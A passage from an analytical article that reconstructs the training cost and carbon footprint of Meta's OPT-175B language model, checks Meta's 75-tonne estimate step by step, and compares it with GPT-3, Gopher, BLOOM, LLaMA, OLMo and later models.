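That is a third of the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that the same rule gives for OPT-175B. Cottier priced such a run at $290,000 on owned hardware and $960,000 on hardware rented without a discount. Meta chose its settings before the result was published, and it would have needed a corpus more than six times as large to avoid repeating text. Equal predicted loss also doesn't guarantee equal performance on particular tasks. Still, Amazon's AlexaTM, which has 20 billion parameters and roughly followed this recipe, beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks.

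### The price of such a run now

Newer hardware has cut the cost much further. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the cost of training a GPT-3-sized model on 300 billion tokens at $162,000. They extrapolated from a test on 128 H100s with software from December 2024, and assumed $1.42 per GPU-hour with no profit for a cloud provider. The comparable A100 figure is therefore the $700,000 an owner would pay, roughly four times as much.

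Some of that fall comes from using 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic used to train OPT-175B. Based on the energy use Patel and Nishball report for each format, a 16-bit run would cost about $240,000. Their 8-bit price covers one successful run and excludes experiments and failed attempts. Cottier's threefold multiplier would bring the 8-bit total to nearly $500,000.

H100s have since become cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of an H100 in July 2026 at $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company that owns its GPUs. At that rate and the same training speed, the $162,000 run would cost about $134,000.

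## The 75-tonne carbon figure and the comparison with GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing OPT-175B emitted 75 tonnes of CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale). They compare this with 500 tonnes for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher, and state in their abstract that OPT-175B had 1/7th of GPT-3's carbon footprint. They add in a footnote that the total is "roughly 2× higher" when it includes ablations (runs that test the effect of single changes), baselines (the smaller OPT models) and downtime.

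Meta's 500-tonne figure for GPT-3 comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, in which Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) estimate 552 tonnes. Meta may have rounded this down, or it may have taken out the data centre's overhead, which leaves 502. GPT-3's emissions are 6.7 times OPT-175B's with the 500-tonne figure and 7.4 times with 552, so both round to the "1/7th" comparison. Patterson and colleagues put one passenger's round trip between San Francisco and New York at 1.2 tonnes, so Meta's 75 tonnes equal about 62 such trips.

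### Rebuilding the figure

The standard calculation has two steps:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × PUE

emissions = energy × carbon intensity

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Carbon intensity is the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which depends on the local grid.

Zhang and colleagues' discussion of emissions gives only the total, but later papers supply the inputs. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its next family of language models, assumes that OPT-175B took 34 days on 992 GPUs at 400 watts each, the A100's rated maximum. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, list 324 MWh and 231 grams per kilowatt-hour for OPT. Leaving out PUE, the calculation is:

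992 GPUs × 34 days × 24 hours = 809,472 GPU-hours

809,472 GPU-hours × 0.4 kW = 324 MWh

324 MWh × 0.231 tonnes per MWh = 74.8 tonnes

The energy figure follows from the number of GPUs, their rated power and the number of days. The carbon intensity is harder to check. Luccioni and colleagues write that they took the intensities from the models' own papers, but dividing 75 tonnes by 324 MWh also gives 231 grams per kWh. If someone obtained the intensity that way, the figures in the last line would match automatically.

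The OPT team confirmed to Luccioni and colleagues that the 75 tonnes excludes PUE. The BLOOM study's own entries for OPT are slightly inconsistent, however. It lists 70 tonnes without PUE and 76.3 with a PUE of 1.09, but multiplying its energy and carbon intensity figures gives 75 and 82. The 1.09 is also only a stand-in, because it comes from Meta's sustainability report and Meta trained the model in Microsoft's cloud. Patterson and colleagues list 1.10 for the Microsoft data centre where OpenAI trained GPT-3, which is probably closer and also gives 82 tonnes.

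The 75-tonne figure is almost certainly for a run without failures. Thirty-four days is the ideal time on 992 GPUs, and the real run took about two months. The footnote lists downtime as an extra, and Zhang and colleagues contrast a theoretical estimate that assumes no failures with one that covers the whole development of a model. In principle, 324 MWh could still be a measurement of the real run, if the GPUs averaged about 220 watts over 62 days.

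The figure of 400 watts per GPU is too high for the GPUs themselves, which rarely draw their maximum for long, but it leaves out processors, memory, fans and network equipment. On the French cluster that trained BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues measured 200 kW for the whole system with 384 A100s running, or about 520 watts per GPU including cooling. At that rate, OPT-175B's ideal run would have used about 420 MWh and emitted 97 tonnes.

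### Where the factor of seven comes from

Patterson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh on a grid emitting 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. The gap to OPT-175B divides into two parts:

1,287 ÷ 324 = 4.0 (less electricity)

429 ÷ 231 = 1.86 (cleaner grid)

4.0 × 1.86 = 7.4

The two models needed almost the same amount of useful computation, so the difference in electricity depends on how fast the GPUs worked, how much power they drew and whether each estimate includes overhead.

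| Factor | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per GPU | 125 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 2.50 |
| Utilization, without recomputation | 20% | 35% | 1.76 |
| Power per GPU | 330 W | 400 W | 0.83 |
| PUE | 1.10 | Left out | 1.10 |
| Carbon intensity | 429 g/kWh | 231 g/kWh | 1.86 |
| All factors multiplied | | | 7.4 |

GPT-3's figure includes a PUE of 1.10 and OPT-175B's doesn't, but using 502 tonnes for GPT-3 removes that difference. The power figures also differ in what they cover. OpenAI measured 330 watts per GPU for GPT-3, including the rest of the server, which is 10% above the V100's rated maximum of 300 watts. Adding the same 10% to the A100 gives 440 watts. With that power and a PUE of 1.10, OPT-175B's footprint rises to about 91 tonnes, and GPT-3's is six times as large instead of seven.

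The grid's carbon intensity is the least certain factor. Patterson and colleagues had no figure for the data centre where OpenAI trained GPT-3, so they used the US average for 2020. The actual grid could have been much cleaner or dirtier. Both models were trained in Microsoft data centres, and on a grid with the same carbon intensity as OPT-175B's, training GPT-3 would have emitted 297 tonnes, about four times Meta's figure.

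In its announcement, Meta AI credits the smaller footprint to its own sharding software combined with NVIDIA's tensor parallelism. This overstates the role of software, which affects only the utilization factor of 1.76, and the A100's larger memory explains part of that factor. Meta's code was only about 5% faster than NVIDIA's on a model of this size. At NVIDIA's speed, OPT-175B would have emitted 79 tonnes, so by this measure Meta's software saved about four tonnes.

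Most of the remaining gap comes from newer GPUs and the carbon intensity of the electricity grid. The OPT paper's explanation is fairer than the announcement's because it also cites the latest NVIDIA hardware, but neither mentions the grid as a reason.

The comparison with Gopher has a different problem, which is that Gopher's 380 tonnes are based on a net carbon intensity. According to *Scaling Language Models*, the figure includes a PUE of 1.08 and uses 330 grams per kilowatt-hour, after subtracting the clean electricity Google buys on the same grid in the same hour. Patterson and colleagues give 403 grams before that subtraction for Google's Georgia data centre, where DeepMind trained Gopher. At that intensity, Gopher's footprint would be 464 tonnes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accounting methods are not standardized.

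### Meta's second figure

In February 2023, Meta published another footprint for the same run. *LLaMA* gives OPT-175B 356 MWh and 137 tonnes, nearly twice the original figure. The GPU-hours and the power per GPU are the same as in the reconstruction above, and two changes explain the whole difference:

| Step | Emissions |
|---|---|
| 324 MWh at 231 g/kWh | 75 tonnes |
| Adding a PUE of 1.10 (356 MWh) | 82 tonnes |
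| Replacing the grid with the US average of 385 g/kWh | 137 tonnes |

Meta wanted to compare several models as if it had trained them all in the same data centre. A shared carbon intensity is sensible for that purpose because it removes the advantage of a clean grid. But 82 tonnes is a better estimate than 137 of what OPT-175B emitted, if the figure of 231 grams per kilowatt-hour is right.

The choice of grid reverses the order of BLOOM and OPT-175B. On the grids that Meta lists for each model, BLOOM emitted 27 tonnes and OPT-175B emitted 82. On the US average grid, BLOOM comes to 183 tonnes and OPT-175B to 137. BLOOM used more electricity, but its French grid emitted only 57 grams per kilowatt-hour.

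The same adjustment narrows the gap between OPT-175B and GPT-3. At 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, GPT-3's 1,287 MWh would cause 495 tonnes of emissions, or 3.6 times OPT-175B's 137. This ratio is better for judging how efficiently the two teams trained their models.

### Downtime and development

Hardware failures and instability added about 28 days to the final run. If all 992 GPUs had drawn full power for 62 days, the total would have been:

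992 × 62 × 24 × 0.4 kW = 590 MWh

590 MWh × 0.231 = 136 tonnes

Downtime therefore added at most about 62 tonnes, before adjusting for PUE. The true figure is lower because waiting GPUs draw less power. In Luccioni and colleagues' measurements, idle servers, networking and cooling accounted for 45.5% of the power that the French cluster used during training. If OPT's cluster had drawn that share of its training power for all 28 days, downtime would have added 28 tonnes. Some of the lost time went to repeating work at full power, so downtime probably added between 28 and 62 tonnes.

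The footnote's doubling leaves 75 tonnes for downtime, ablations and baselines together, which looks barely enough. The eight smaller OPT models have 120 billion parameters in total. If Meta trained each on 300 billion tokens as efficiently as OPT-175B, their training took 69% as much computation and emitted about 51 tonnes. Adding downtime brings the total above 75 tonnes even without ablations. The footnote may exclude the 66-billion-parameter model, which Meta had not yet released when it announced OPT-175B. Without that model, the baselines come to 23 tonnes and the doubling is plausible. "2× higher" could also literally mean three times the original figure, or 225 tonnes, although other researchers have taken it to mean double.

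The size of the cluster also puts an upper limit on its emissions. At full power for all 92 days of the project, the team's 1,024 GPUs would have used 904 MWh and emitted 209 tonnes. Smaller models that Meta trained on other machines would add to that total.

In its announcement, Meta AI says that research and development can in some cases take ten times the resources of the final training. Applied to OPT-175B's 75 tonnes, that ratio would give about 750 tonnes, far more than this cluster could have caused in three months. Meta AI was describing the industry in general, and the ratio shouldn't be applied to this model.

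Other projects give an idea of the usual range:

| Models | Final training | Training and development | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 75 tonnes | About 150 tonnes | 2.0 |
| BLOOM | 24.7 tonnes | 66.3 tonnes | 2.7 |
| LLaMA, four models | 300 tonnes | 1,015 tonnes | 3.4 |
| OLMo, a series of models | 312 tonnes | 471 tonnes | 1.5 |

*BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced that model, attributes 37% of the project's emissions to the final training. Most of the rest came from intermediate models, especially one with 104 billion parameters. The project released some of these models, so they were useful in their own right. The LLaMA total is a rough estimate. Meta says development took 2,048 GPUs for about five months, but its energy figure corresponds to only four months at full power.

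For the OLMo figures, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) recorded one server's power use throughout each run and scaled it up, as described in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. Their development phase involved 813 runs and emitted 159 tonnes, about half as much as the final training. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites this work for the claim that development can make up at least half of a model's total footprint. Development accounts for only about a third of the total in the OLMo data, though its share is well over half for BLOOM.

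### Manufacturing and use

None of Meta's figures for OPT-175B includes embodied carbon, the emissions from making the hardware. Researchers estimate a training run's share by dividing a machine's manufacturing emissions by the hours it will work over its lifetime, then multiplying by the hours the run used it. NVIDIA did not publish manufacturing emissions for these GPUs, so the estimates rely on substitute figures.

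For BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues assumed manufacturing emissions of 2,500 kg of CO2e for a server without its GPUs and 150 kg for each GPU. Over a six-year life at 85% use, that comes to about 10 grams per GPU-hour. Morrison and colleagues used the same manufacturing figures but assumed a four-year life, which gives 13 grams. *Green500* (2026), a study of a cluster of H100 GPUs, estimates 23 grams per GPU-hour because it also counts the network, storage, administration servers and spare parts.

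At these rates, OPT-175B's 809,472 GPU-hours add 8 to 19 tonnes to the 75, an increase of 11 to 25%. The hardware was also unavailable to others while it stood idle or ran experiments, so the project's share could instead be based on all 1,024 GPUs for three months, which raises it to between 23 and 52 tonnes. The higher rate is for newer hardware, so it is only a rough guide to an A100 cluster.

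The 75-tonne figure also leaves out use of the finished model, for which there is no good total. The closest evidence again comes from BLOOM, which Luccioni and colleagues ran on 16 A100s in Google's cloud for about 18 days. It answered 230,768 requests in that time, and running it emitted about 19 kg of CO2e a day. Much of the electricity went to keeping the model ready in memory, even when no requests arrived.

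At that rate, one installation would need nearly 11 years to emit 75 tonnes. But Meta had given 668 institutions access to OPT-175B by late July 2022, and if all of them had run it continuously, their combined emissions would have passed 75 tonnes in six days. Most probably didn't, but emissions from use can quickly exceed those from training when many people run their own copy. Sharing the model also saves emissions when it replaces another training run, which was one of Zhang and colleagues' reasons for releasing it.

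### Later disclosures

Morrison and colleagues' accounting is much more complete than Meta's in 2022. Their total of 493 tonnes consists of 471 for training and development and 22 for manufacturing, and covers models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. Because they measured only the GPUs' power, they describe their energy figures as a lower bound.

Their measurements also show the weakness of assuming that a GPU always draws its maximum power. An H100 rated at 700 watts drew more than 600 watts during active training, but just over 100 watts while the software saved a checkpoint.

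A small model can now have a larger training carbon footprint than OPT-175B. OLMo 2 13B has a thirteenth of OPT-175B's parameters, but its final training emitted 101 tonnes, compared with 75 for OPT-175B. It processed 5.6 trillion tokens, nearly 19 times as many as OPT-175B, so by the 6 × rule it needed about 40% more computation. It used less electricity, at 230 MWh, but the grid had a higher carbon intensity.

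Commercial models can emit far more than OPT-175B. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, by the French developer Mistral AI, reports 20,400 tonnes for its Mistral Large 2 model up to January 2025. That is 272 times OPT-175B's 75 tonnes, but it includes 18 months of use. According to TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create*, training and use together caused 85.5% of the emissions, or about 17,400 tonnes. Because that share doesn't separate training from use, a direct comparison with OPT-175B isn't possible.

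*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates emissions of about 15,000 tonnes from training alone for OpenAI's GPT-4, 200 times Meta's figure for OPT-175B. This is an outside estimate based on assumed inputs, and the same method can be far off. It gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, against published figures of 50 to 80, because the assumed location and electricity mix are wrong.
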